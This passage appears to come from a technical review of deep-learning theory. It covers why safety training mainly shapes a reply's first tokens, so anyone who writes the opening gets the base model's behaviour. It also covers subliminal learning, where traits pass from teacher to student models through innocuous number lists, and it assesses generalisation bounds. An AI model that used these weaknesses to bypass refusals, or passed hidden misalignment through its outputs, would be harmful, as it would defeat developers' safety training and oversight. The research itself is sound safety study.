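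The change is therefore smaller at each later token, but the later tokens together may still contribute more to the total. By the chain rule, the per-token divergences add up when the text comes from the aligned model. For example, five early tokens at 1.8 each would contribute 9, and 100 later ones at 0.5 each would contribute 50.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove a theorem about why later tokens change so little. They assume that after some position, the base model gives each next token in every training reply a probability above 1 − ε. The idea is that once a refusal has begun, the base model can already finish it.

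The main step is about the softmax, which turns a score z for each token into a probability. If y is the correct token, then

log p_y = z_y − log Σ exp(z_j)

and the derivative of log p_y with respect to z_y is 1 − p_y. Training therefore pushes up the score of a correct token with a strength of 0.9 if its probability is 0.1, but only 0.01 if its probability is 0.99.

In the full proof, the squares of the derivatives of all the probabilities with respect to all the scores sum to at most 1 − p_y², which is below 2ε. If the scores change with the weights at a rate of at most C, each late token's gradient is below C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). After one small training step, the model is still almost as confident at late positions, so the same argument applies to the next step. The theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

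The softmax step of the argument holds for any classifier that ends in a softmax. A photograph that an image classifier already labels "cat" with probability 0.99 has little effect on further training. Autoregression only explains why the language model is confident at late positions. During training, the model predicts each token after reading the correct earlier tokens, so by the tenth token it has read the start of a refusal. A classifier that labels the frames of a video, and sees the correct label of the previous frame each time, could show the same pattern. It would be unsure about the first frame and confident about the rest, so training would mostly change how it labels the first.

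### Confidence near one half

Lyu and colleagues measured the confidence of two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. The average probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off around 0.5. They describe this as evidence for a soft version of their assumption, not as a literal verification.

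The difference between 0.5 and a value near 1 matters a great deal for the theorem. At ε = 0.5, the bound is vacuous because it limits the sum of squares to 1, and that sum is below 1 for every softmax distribution. The table compares the push on the correct token's score for five early tokens and 200 late ones.

| Tokens | Probability of each | Push on each | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 early tokens | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
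| 200 late tokens, with near-certainty as the theorem assumes | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 200 late tokens, near the measured average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 |

The totals are upper limits, since pushes from different tokens may partly cancel. But the average push depends only on the average probability. The average push is 0.5 whether every late token has probability 0.5, or half of them have probability near 1 and the other half near 0.

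A weaker version of the argument may still work. Many late tokens have good alternatives, such as "help" and "assist", and some of the push only moves probability between them. Suppose we raise the scores of all the tokens that would continue the refusal by the same small amount. The derivative of the correct token's log-probability is then 1 − S, where S is the total probability of those tokens. If S is 0.99, training hardly pushes the model towards refusing at that position, although it may still change the wording considerably. To test this, we would have to measure S, because we can't work it out from the probability of the exact next token.

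The theorem also covers only training that moves the weights a limited distance, because it requires smaller steps when training takes more of them. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the change at late positions is at most 0.01. If the limit C holds at early positions too, a similar calculation shows that no early token's probability can change by more than about 6 percentage points. Safety training that turns compliance into refusal has to change early tokens' probabilities by far more than that, so the theorem doesn't cover it under these conditions.

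Bach and colleagues give a different explanation, in which gradients get weaker at later positions regardless of confidence. They argue, without proving a theorem, that later tokens depend on longer contexts and that early tokens receive extra training signal because they influence all later predictions. In a transformer, however, the loss at token 200 passes through the same number of layers as the loss at token 1. Measuring the gradient at a surprising token late in a reply could separate the two explanations. The gradient should be strong according to Lyu and colleagues' calculation, but weak if position alone weakens gradients.

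The formula for the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty suggests an explanation that doesn't involve gradients. The formula multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that depends only on the text's reward. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the reply refuses, and the opening words settle this. All continuations of a given opening then have the same reward, so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. The model's distribution after that opening is therefore the same as it was before training.

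Even perfect training would therefore be shallow in this case. The same is true of the classifier that first chooses between "cat" and "not cat". If we penalise "fox" and "dog" equally, "not cat" becomes rarer, but "fox" is still nine times as probable as "dog" after it. The shallowness wouldn't matter to users who see only complete outputs, because the model would rarely produce the bad openings, but anyone who can write the opening would get the base model's behaviour from that point on.

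### Equal loss, different behaviour

The training loss also depends very little on how a model continues a prompt that hardly ever occurs in its training data. Reizinger and colleagues call a property of a model non-identifiable if the loss can't determine it, even with unlimited data. In their experiment, the training data consisted of strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Prompts with a b before an a had probability zero, so the loss couldn't determine how the model would continue them.

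The transformer with ordinary training still matched the counts in 43.7% of its completions, while untrained networks scored zero. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others. The two models trained with extra data scored very differently at the same loss, but this doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce such models.

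This non-identifiability applies to any probabilistic predictor. A classifier trained only on photographs of cats, foxes and dogs must still give some label to a photograph of a lorry, and the training loss is the same whichever label it gives. Autoregressive generation also lets a model produce such inputs itself. A classifier's labels don't change the next photograph, but a language model's mistakes become part of its input, so it can end up continuing a text that has probability zero in the training data. The feedback version of the compounding argument is strongest here, because a low training loss guarantees nothing about how the model will continue such a text.

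If every text has positive probability, the lowest possible loss determines all completions, but a model that is only slightly above it may still behave differently. Reizinger and colleagues' proposition about in-context learning is an example. To build the model that fails, we take the original mixture and a long prompt s of worked examples, and swap the probabilities of the two most likely answers after it. If these probabilities are a and c, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is

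P(s) × (a − c) × log(a/c)

With a = 0.9, c = 0.1 and P(s) = 10⁻³⁰, the divergence is about 1.8 × 10⁻³⁰. Longer prompts have lower probabilities, so a long enough prompt brings the divergence below any chosen limit. The altered model can differ for each prompt length, so the proposition doesn't give a single model that fails at every length.

We could do the same to the classifier by swapping "cat" and "fox" on one extremely rare photograph. The proof needs only an input with a small enough probability, so it is generic too.

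Training constrains a model's average behaviour on common kinds of prompt, even if no individual prompt ever repeats. Even an ordinary prompt is improbable. At an average penalty of 2 per token, a 100-token prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. But the probabilities of all 100-token prompts add up to one, so swapping the two answers after every such prompt would produce a divergence of 1.8. Training leaves much more freedom on kinds of prompt that are rare as a group. Which kinds are rare depends on the training data, so we can't tell from the proposition whether they include the prompts that matter for safety.

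Two models can also give the same output for every prompt and still respond differently to further training, because different weights can produce the same function. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn gives the same outputs with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 10 and 0.1. But after one small training step on the same example, with the same step size, the output changes about 50 times as much with the second pair of weights as with the first.

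Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers with the same pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning. The two-weight network has no tokens or sequence, so this form of non-identifiability doesn't depend on autoregression. Because of this non-identifiability, two base models with identical outputs could respond differently to the same safety training.

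## Checking whether a general theorem explains an effect seen in language models

How a model responds to training depends on its weights, even when its outputs look ordinary. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an example they called subliminal learning, in which a language model can acquire a trait, such as a preference for owls, by training on data from another model that has the trait, even if the data contain no mention of it. They also proved a theorem that seems to explain the effect. The theorem holds for many systems besides language models, so we need separate evidence that it explains the effect in language models.

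### Traits passed on through numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the main experiment in four steps.

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
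4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The effect can be large. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. The original model chose cats 3.1% of the time and the student 91.1%. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference for cats, chose them 2.9% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B. It also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. They did not find it in tests with independently initialised models. The effect matters for safety because developers often train one model on another's outputs (distillation), and a misaligned teacher might pass on its misalignment through data that look harmless.

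Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier, using the MNIST handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and learns to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of noise. It never trains on a digit or a label, but afterwards it classifies 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

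The spare outputs carry information because all 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers, which change as the network learns to classify digits. In a similar experiment by Li and colleagues, students scored 75% if they shared the teacher's initial weights and 9.5% if they didn't.

### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem, a teacher and a student start from the same weights and each take one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the core of the proof. Let J be the Jacobian of the outputs the student will learn to match, on the inputs it will see. J is a table of how fast each of these outputs changes with each weight at the shared starting point.

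1. The teacher's step changes its weights by Δ. To a first approximation, this changes the outputs by JΔ.
2. The student's penalty is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At the start, the difference is JΔ, so a gradient step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ.
3. The inner product of the two changes is Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|². This is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative.
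4. If the teacher's change was itself a gradient step of size ε on some loss, that loss has gradient −Δ/ε. The student's step therefore changes the teacher's loss by −(η/ε)|JΔ|², again to a first approximation.

So the student gets better at the teacher's task whatever inputs it trains on, unless the teacher's step has no first-order effect on the outputs for those inputs. With the logarithmic penalty on softmax outputs, another matrix appears between Jᵀ and J, but the inner product still can't be negative.

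For example, suppose a model gives an input (x₁, x₂) the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to give a higher output on (1, 0) raises its w₁ to 0.1. The student then takes one step with η = 0.1 on a different input.

| Student's training input | Teacher's output on it | Change in the student's weights | Student's new output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.1 | (0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 |
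| (−1, 2) | −0.1 | (0.01, −0.02) | 0.01 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the second row, the teacher's output and the input's first number are both negative, so the signs cancel. In the third row, the teacher's new weight has no effect on the output, so the student learns nothing.

The guarantee covers only the teacher's training loss. On the input (1, −1), the teacher's output rises to 0.1, but the output of the student trained on (1, 2) falls to −0.01. A student could therefore get better at the teacher's training examples while moving away from the teacher on related questions.

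The proof uses adjustable weights and gradient steps, but no tokens, prompts or text. It therefore covers any model trained by gradient descent, including a noisy classifier, but not a stochastic map with no weights, which has no Jacobian. Zhang and Chen found the effect in simulated quantum circuits as well as in ordinary image classifiers.

The theorem also doesn't determine the size of the effect. In a second experiment, Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes. Each student started from the weights its teacher had before learning this mistake, and was trained to match only the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. A quantum circuit student made the mistake 95% as often as its teacher, and a narrow classical network 41% as often. Two convolutional networks, the usual design for images, hardly learned the mistake. All the pairs shared starting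 weights, but they differed in how much learning about clothes changed the outputs for digits.

### From one step to hundreds

Real training takes many steps, about 300 for Kitkana and Arora's student, and the Jacobian changes along the way. Zhang and Chen therefore describe the theorem as a local result, valid near the shared starting point. In their experiments, moving the teacher further from that point at first improved the student, because the teacher got better, but beyond a certain distance the student got worse.

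Kitkana and Arora checked whether the student's training steps keep improving its digit classification after the first one. At each step, they compared the gradient for matching the spare outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But the network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space that large would typically have a cosine within about 0.002 of zero.

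They then removed the part of each step that helped with digits. The student's accuracy fell to 10%, though it still matched the spare outputs just as well. So in this network, the student learns digits through a small push repeated over many steps. The intervention would block such a push whatever its source, so this result alone doesn't show that the push comes from the shared weights. The evidence for that is that students with different initial weights failed.

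Li and colleagues track changes in outputs instead of weights. They use a kernel, a matrix that describes how a training step on one input and output changes another output on another input. One kernel describes how the teacher's training on digits changes its spare outputs, and a second describes how the student's training on those spare outputs changes its answers about digits. When the teacher and student share weights, each kernel is the transpose of the other, so their product, like JᵀJ, can't reverse the direction of learning.

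The kernel version's further predictions also held in the MNIST experiment. Accuracy rose steeply as the number of spare outputs went from one to ten and then levelled off, and noise images worked better than real digits. For long training, Li and colleagues assume without proof that the disturbances from other examples and from changing weights are noise that averages out to zero.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proves a version for any number of steps. It separately adds up the pushes towards the trait and the disturbances over a whole training run. If the first total is larger than the size of the second, the student ends up with more of the trait. However, the hypothesis nearly contains the conclusion, and we can check whether the hypothesis holds only by measuring a particular run.

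### Prompted teachers and low-rank adapters

The theorem fits the MNIST experiment well, because the teacher starts from the same weights as the student and then moves away from them. In the main language-model experiment, the teacher's preference comes from an instruction in its prompt. The teacher's weights never change, so Δ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply as stated. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect with teachers they had fine-tuned to have the preference, and those experiments fit the theorem better.

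*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) may narrow the gap. It finds that the instruction to love an animal acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed list of values added to the model's internal activity, much as persona features do in emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on the numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote those numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed over half of its new preference.

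Adding a fixed vector at some layer is equivalent to changing a bias weight there. A prompted teacher may therefore behave roughly like one whose weights have changed, although the change may be too large for the theorem to apply.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, got a different result with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Students of teachers given a steering vector learned that vector, but students of prompted teachers did not, even when they acquired the preference just as strongly. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies calculated their vectors. Blank and colleagues measured how the instruction changed the model's activity, while Hadley and Gultepe used the model's responses to requests such as "Tell me about cats".

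Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning in language models is an artefact of low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable additions to a model's weight matrices. An adapter's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change a matrix. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weaker above and below these ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained.

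The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. A student model trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt, but 12.9% when tested with no system prompt.

Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights or when they used plain gradient descent. Transfer required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The theorem is about plain gradient descent on all the weights, so its mechanism must have been too weak to produce a visible preference in those runs.

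Neither low-rank adapters nor an adaptive optimiser is necessary for transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced it in Pythia-160M, a small base model, by training all the weights with plain gradient descent. With adapters, plain gradient descent worked at least as well as an adaptive optimiser once they had raised its learning rate several hundredfold. But in these tests, students that showed strong transfer also became considerably worse at predicting text in general. Low-rank training therefore affects the strength of the effect, but calling the effect an artefact of low-rank training overstates its role.

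Shared weights don't guarantee a visible effect either. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students chose the target animal almost every time. Tang and colleagues ran the experiment on versions of Pythia-160M saved at different points in pretraining, always starting the teacher and student from the same version. Transfer was weak in the earlier versions, even though their teachers already had a nearly perfect preference. It rose sharply in later versions. The theorem applies equally to every version, so it doesn't explain the rise.

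### Transfer between different models

The most direct test of whether shared weights are necessary is to use teachers and students that don't share them. Tang and colleagues did this with Pythia and OLMo base models. They fine-tuned teachers on sentences such as "My favorite animal is the dog" and trained students on numbers the teachers generated. They measured how much probability each student assigned to the target animal at the end of a similar sentence.

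For every pair of models, control students also trained on numbers that the teacher's model generated before it had the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| *Pythia* | | |
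| same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| *OLMo* | | |
| same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
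| *Across sizes and families* | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

"Initial weights" here means the random weights before pretraining, but the theorem requires the two models to have the same weights at the start of fine-tuning. Two models with the same initial weights but a different data order have different weights by then, so only the "same model" rows meet the theorem's hypothesis.

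Transfer occurred in every row. With both initial weights and data order changed, 19% of Pythia runs beat every control, while chance would seldom produce more than about 2%. The gains were usually small, but the largest in that row was 61 points. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings, and the percentages depend on which ones they included. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text. In OLMo, the training hardly affected text prediction.

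Among Pythia models trained on the same data in different orders, sharing initial weights raised the share of successful runs from 19% to 47%. Among OLMo models trained on different corpora, the share was 37% with or without shared initial weights.

Tang and colleagues also tested a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from a different model transferred preferences more strongly than a teacher built from the student's own base model.

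Here the student's training signal includes the teacher's raised probability for the word "bear", even if the word never appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, leaving animal names out of the calculation sharply reduced transfer. So part of this effect is easier to explain than transfer through numbers.

### A sufficient condition is not a necessary one

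These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives only a sufficient condition. If two models share their starting weights and take one small step each, the student doesn't move against the teacher. The theorem doesn't rule out trait transfer between models with different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues' negative results made shared starting weights look necessary, and Li and colleagues call them a strict prerequisite, but their evidence for this comes from MNIST.

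A developer who thought shared weights were necessary might generate training data with a model from another family and assume this removed the risk. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, and the experiments on Pythia and OLMo are evidence against it.

In the two-weight model, transfer can occur even when the student and teacher start with different weights. Suppose the student starts at (0, 0.5) instead of (0, 0) and trains on the input (1, 2). Its output there is 1 and the teacher's is 0.1, so its weights change by (−0.09, −0.18), and w₁ moves away from the teacher's value. A control student that trains on the teacher's original output of 0 changes by (−0.10, −0.20). Compared with the control, the student gains (0.01, 0.02), the same as it did with shared starting weights.

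In general, the difference between the two students' first steps is ηJ_SᵀJ_TΔ, where J_S and J_T are the student's and the teacher's Jacobians. In the two-weight model, the Jacobian doesn't depend on the weights, so J_S and J_T are always equal. In a neural network, different weights usually give different Jacobians, so the guarantee no longer holds. But the student may still gain the trait if the two models connect numbers with animals in similar ways.

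This may explain why different weights stop transfer in MNIST but only weaken it in language models. The spare outputs in MNIST had no training before distillation, so their connections to the digits are random and differ between networks. Language models learn from similar text to predict the same words and numbers, so they may develop some of the same connections. No experiment here tested this explanation directly.

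### What the numbers carry

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the connections are "non-semantic", meaning they are accidents of a particular network's weights. A semantic connection, by contrast, might lead a model that loves cats to write more nines, because cats are said to have nine lives. They reasoned that random noise in the weights should obscure semantic connections but add to accidental ones. When they gave a teacher and its student the same noise, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They conclude that accidental connections are key to transfer, and that the teacher and student must therefore share initial weights.

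The first conclusion fits the large advantage of same-model pairs in Tang and colleagues' table, but the second doesn't fit the transfer between different models. Accidental connections may cause most of the transfer within a model, while shared connections cause the weaker transfer between models.

The signal can be very simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists. They took lists from the original model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order of the numbers and any link to the prompt. In one case, students trained on the teacher's real lists gave "dog" a probability of 73%, compared with 46% for students trained on the artificial lists and 1% for controls. Number frequencies alone therefore preserved 62% of the transfer.

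Across four animals and three Pythia models, they kept between 40% and 92%, but in OLMo they kept only 5% to 36%. Earlier experiments on GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma found that shuffling numbers between a teacher's answers sharply reduced transfer, so in those models the signal must depend more on order or context. These results are all compatible with the theorem, which requires only that the teacher's change affects the outputs the student learns from.

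Giving the teacher and student different noise could also help separate accidental connections from shared ones. Hadley and Gultepe always gave them the same noise. With different noise, accidental connections would no longer match, but shared ones should partly survive. If transfer within a model then fell to the level seen between different models, accidental connections would account for most of the difference.

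## Judging whether a correct theorem is informative about deep learning

The theorem on subliminal learning is correct, but researchers still had to run experiments to find out how large the effect is and which models it occurs between. Even when a proof is valid and its assumptions hold, we may learn almost nothing from the conclusion about the networks developers train. Five questions help to judge whether a theorem has this problem.

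1. At the sizes of real models and datasets, is the bound tighter than a trivial one?
2. Does the conclusion differ between systems that behave differently?
3. Does the theorem contain a quantity that someone can measure or change?
4. Did the theory predict a result before anyone ran the experiment?
5. Would the same argument prove something that we know to be false?

### Bounds that beat guessing

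A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's error rate on new data, calculated from its performance on the training data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) calls a bound vacuous if the limit is trivial, such as an error rate above 100%. Classical bounds are often vacuous for neural networks because they grow with the number of weights.

One old bound copes better. Before seeing the data, we give every possible model h a prior probability P(h). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

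error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

where n is the number of independent training examples. The proof has two steps.

1. For a single model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the effect of luck. The probability that the training error is lower than the true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).
2. We choose t separately for each model so that this probability equals δP(h). The probabilities of all these failures then add up to at most δ.

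Suppose a network has a million weights of 16 bits each, and every setting of the weights has the same prior probability. Then log 1/P(h) is about 11 million. With 50,000 training images, the square-root term in the bound is 10.5, so the bound allows an error rate of 1,050%.

We can get a tighter bound by giving more prior probability to models with short descriptions, roughly 2^(−C) for a model that compresses to C bits. To get the square root down to 0.1 with 50,000 images, the network would have to compress to about 180 bytes. Trained networks compress surprisingly well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites a 16.6% bound on the error rate of an image classifier with millions of weights.

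*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. The model had GPT-2's architecture, with 124 million weights, but training adjusted only a much smaller set of numbers, which determined how the weights in some layers changed. The other weights kept their random starting values. Each document counted as one training example.

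| | Compressed model | Ordinary model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on wrong next tokens | 96.41% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Upper limit on the penalty per token | 12.12 bits | 70.76 bits | 15.62 bits |
| Measured penalty on held-out text | 10.53 bits | 4.35 bits | – |

Someone who chose between the compressed model and the ordinary one by their bounds would choose the worse model. The compressed model provably beats guessing, but it often writes ungrammatical text. The ordinary model writes reasonable sentences and does far better on held-out text, even though its bound is vacuous.

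Counting tokens instead of documents gives many more examples. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) did this with 1.2 trillion tokens and versions of Llama 2 stored at two bits per weight. They showed that the 7-billion-parameter model predicts the wrong next token at most 47.50% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter model at most 58.26%.

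These bounds are far below the error rate of guessing, but they also rank the models wrongly. At two bits per weight, the square root is about 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger one. Subtracting these from the bounds leaves error rates of roughly 41% and 38% on the text itself. The larger model predicts better, but its bound is worse only because its file is bigger.

The token-level bound limits only the average error when the next token is drawn afresh after contexts that occurred in the data, so it doesn't cover new prompts.

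*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the penalty that improves as models grow. The bound is for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. At this ratio, larger models have the same number of weights per token as smaller ones, but their loss varies less from token to token, and rounding their weights raises their loss less. With typical values, the bound is about 3.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of the penalty when we use natural logarithms), compared with 11 for guessing. The training loss makes up about 2 of the 3.8 nats.

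Zhu, Alur and Kang (July 2026) extended the approach to post-training in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, then trained a second copy, with far fewer adjustable parameters, to imitate the first. The second copy's guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and only 6 to 11 points below the copy's actual accuracy.

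For the mathematics questions, the penalty for the copy's size was about 7 or 8 points. The formula gives a penalty of that size only if everything the copy learned in post-training fits into less than a kilobyte. Zhu and colleagues note that the guarantee fails if users' questions come from a different source, and that nobody has shown that this much compression is possible for much larger models. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 paper on impossibility results, similarly reports that its bound for low-rank adapters becomes vacuous above rank 32.

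Testing a model on held-out data gives a tighter guarantee than any of these bounds. If we choose the model before testing it on 10,000 fresh questions, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. This follows from the same formula with P(h) = 1, because we are considering only one model. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) likewise describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. Compression bounds are more useful as explanations, because they connect success on new data to a property we can check in the trained model.

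### Real labels and random labels

In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned these labels perfectly. Networks of the same design trained on the true labels also did well on new photographs, which is impossible when the labels are random.

This experiment exposed a weakness in many classical bounds. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. It depends on what the networks could learn, so it is the same whether the training labels are real or random. As Wilson recounts, Zhang and colleagues concluded that no measure with the same value in both cases can explain why networks generalise.

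The compression bound does distinguish the two cases. With ten classes, a random label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels therefore can't be compressed to less than about 166,000 bits, except by extraordinary luck. Its training error is zero, but the square root in the bound is at least √(log 10 / 2), or 1.07, so the bound is above 100% however many photographs we use. Real labels follow patterns, so a network can fit them with a much shorter description.

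Lotfi and colleagues found a similar result for text. When they shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, their bound on the rate of wrong next-token predictions became vacuous. Their bound on the penalty was still better than guessing, perhaps because some words are still more common than others in shuffled text.

The token-level bounds also distinguish transformers from Markov chains, which predict the next token by counting which tokens followed the last few tokens in the training data. Lotfi and colleagues restricted how many earlier tokens each kind of model could use. The table gives the resulting upper limits on the penalty, in bits per token.

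| Earlier tokens visible | GPT-2 | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | – |

The table of counts has the better bound when the context is at most one earlier token. With longer contexts, the table has to store too many combinations, while the transformer can use the extra tokens without a matching increase in size. But almost all of the improvement in the transformer's bound comes from the first four tokens. The next 1,020 lower it by only 0.3 bits, so we can learn little from the bound about how well the model uses long contexts.

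Theorems about safety can fail this check in the same way Rademacher complexity does. The diagonal argument about hallucination gives the same conclusion for a chatbot that errs once in a million answers as for one that is always wrong. The limit on detecting machine-written text does better because it depends on how much that text differs from human-written text.

### A quantity to measure or change

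The always-bad component in the theorem about long prompts has a weight α, but nobody can isolate that component in a real model. Sharpness, a quantity from the theory of training, is much easier to work with. It is the largest curvature of the loss as a function of the network's weights.

Suppose there is only one weight, x, and the loss is sx²/2, so that s is the curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate η replaces x by

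x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate and s is the sharpness. If ηs is 1.9, this factor is −0.9 and x shrinks towards the minimum at zero, but if ηs is 2.1, the factor is −1.1 and x lands further from the minimum at every step. Training is therefore stable only while the sharpness is below 2/η.

Real networks move towards this limit on their own. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which three kinds of image classifier were trained by gradient descent, using the whole dataset at every step. The sharpness rose gradually and then stayed near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. That level is 100 at a learning rate of 0.02, and 200 if the learning rate is halved. An experimenter can therefore set the learning rate, measure the sharpness and check whether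 it is close to 2/η.

The one-weight calculation doesn't explain why training continues after reaching the limit. Later work traced this to changes in the curvature, with the swings pushing the weights towards flatter regions and lowering the sharpness again. It is still unclear why the sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks. The theory is also less complete for the methods that developers use to train language models, which estimate each step from a small batch of data and adapt the step size to each weight.

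The result does not involve text, so it applies generally to systems that learn by gradient descent. It is informative because it gives a numerical prediction for each training run.

### A prediction made in advance

Large models are too expensive to train many times with different settings, so developers would like to find the best learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This fails with the standard setup because the best learning rate falls as networks get wider.

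Greg Yang and Edward Hu asked how a network's starting weights and learning rates should change as its width goes to infinity, so that training neither diverges nor leaves the network's internal features almost unchanged. They proposed a set of scaling rules called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. If a network approaches a well-behaved limit under these rules, its best learning rate should also stabilise as it gets wider.

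Experiments confirmed this. Simon and colleagues reproduce results from transformers of different widths trained on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate changed with width under the standard setup but stayed nearly constant under μP. A developer who trusts the theory can use it to choose a learning rate before training the large model.

The theorem describes the infinite limit, so it doesn't by itself guarantee this success, which depends on how quickly the best learning rate settles at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this gap and cite later work that attributes the fast convergence to a few statistics of the network.

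Scaling laws show how much easier it is to explain a result afterwards than to predict it. A language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, training data and compute, and developers use fitted curves to plan training runs. Theorists have attributed the power laws to the geometry of the data, to the way networks pack many features into few dimensions, and to power laws in the tasks themselves. Each of these explanations can produce a power law, so observing one doesn't tell us which explanation is right. Predicting the exponent would help us decide between them, but none can yet do so reliably for a realistic dataset and architecture.

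### Counting the functions that fit

The fifth question is most useful for arguments that count possibilities. In his Scientific American opinion piece, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that a language model can learn an essentially infinite number of functions, and that infinitely many misaligned ones fit any set of safety tests. He concludes that testing can at best create an illusion of safety.

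(A network with a fixed number of weights, each stored with a fixed number of bits, can represent only finitely many functions. The number is so large that this makes no difference to the argument.)

The same argument applies to an ordinary classifier. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs, each with the label 0 or 1, and the classifier has learned the right labels for 60 of them. There are 2⁴⁰ ways to label the other 40, and all of them fit the training data. Only about one in 900 of these labelings gets at least 30 of the 40 right. If each were equally likely, we would expect the classifier to do no better than a coin toss on new inputs. Real classifiers do much better, so counting functions is a bad way to estimate what a trained network will do.

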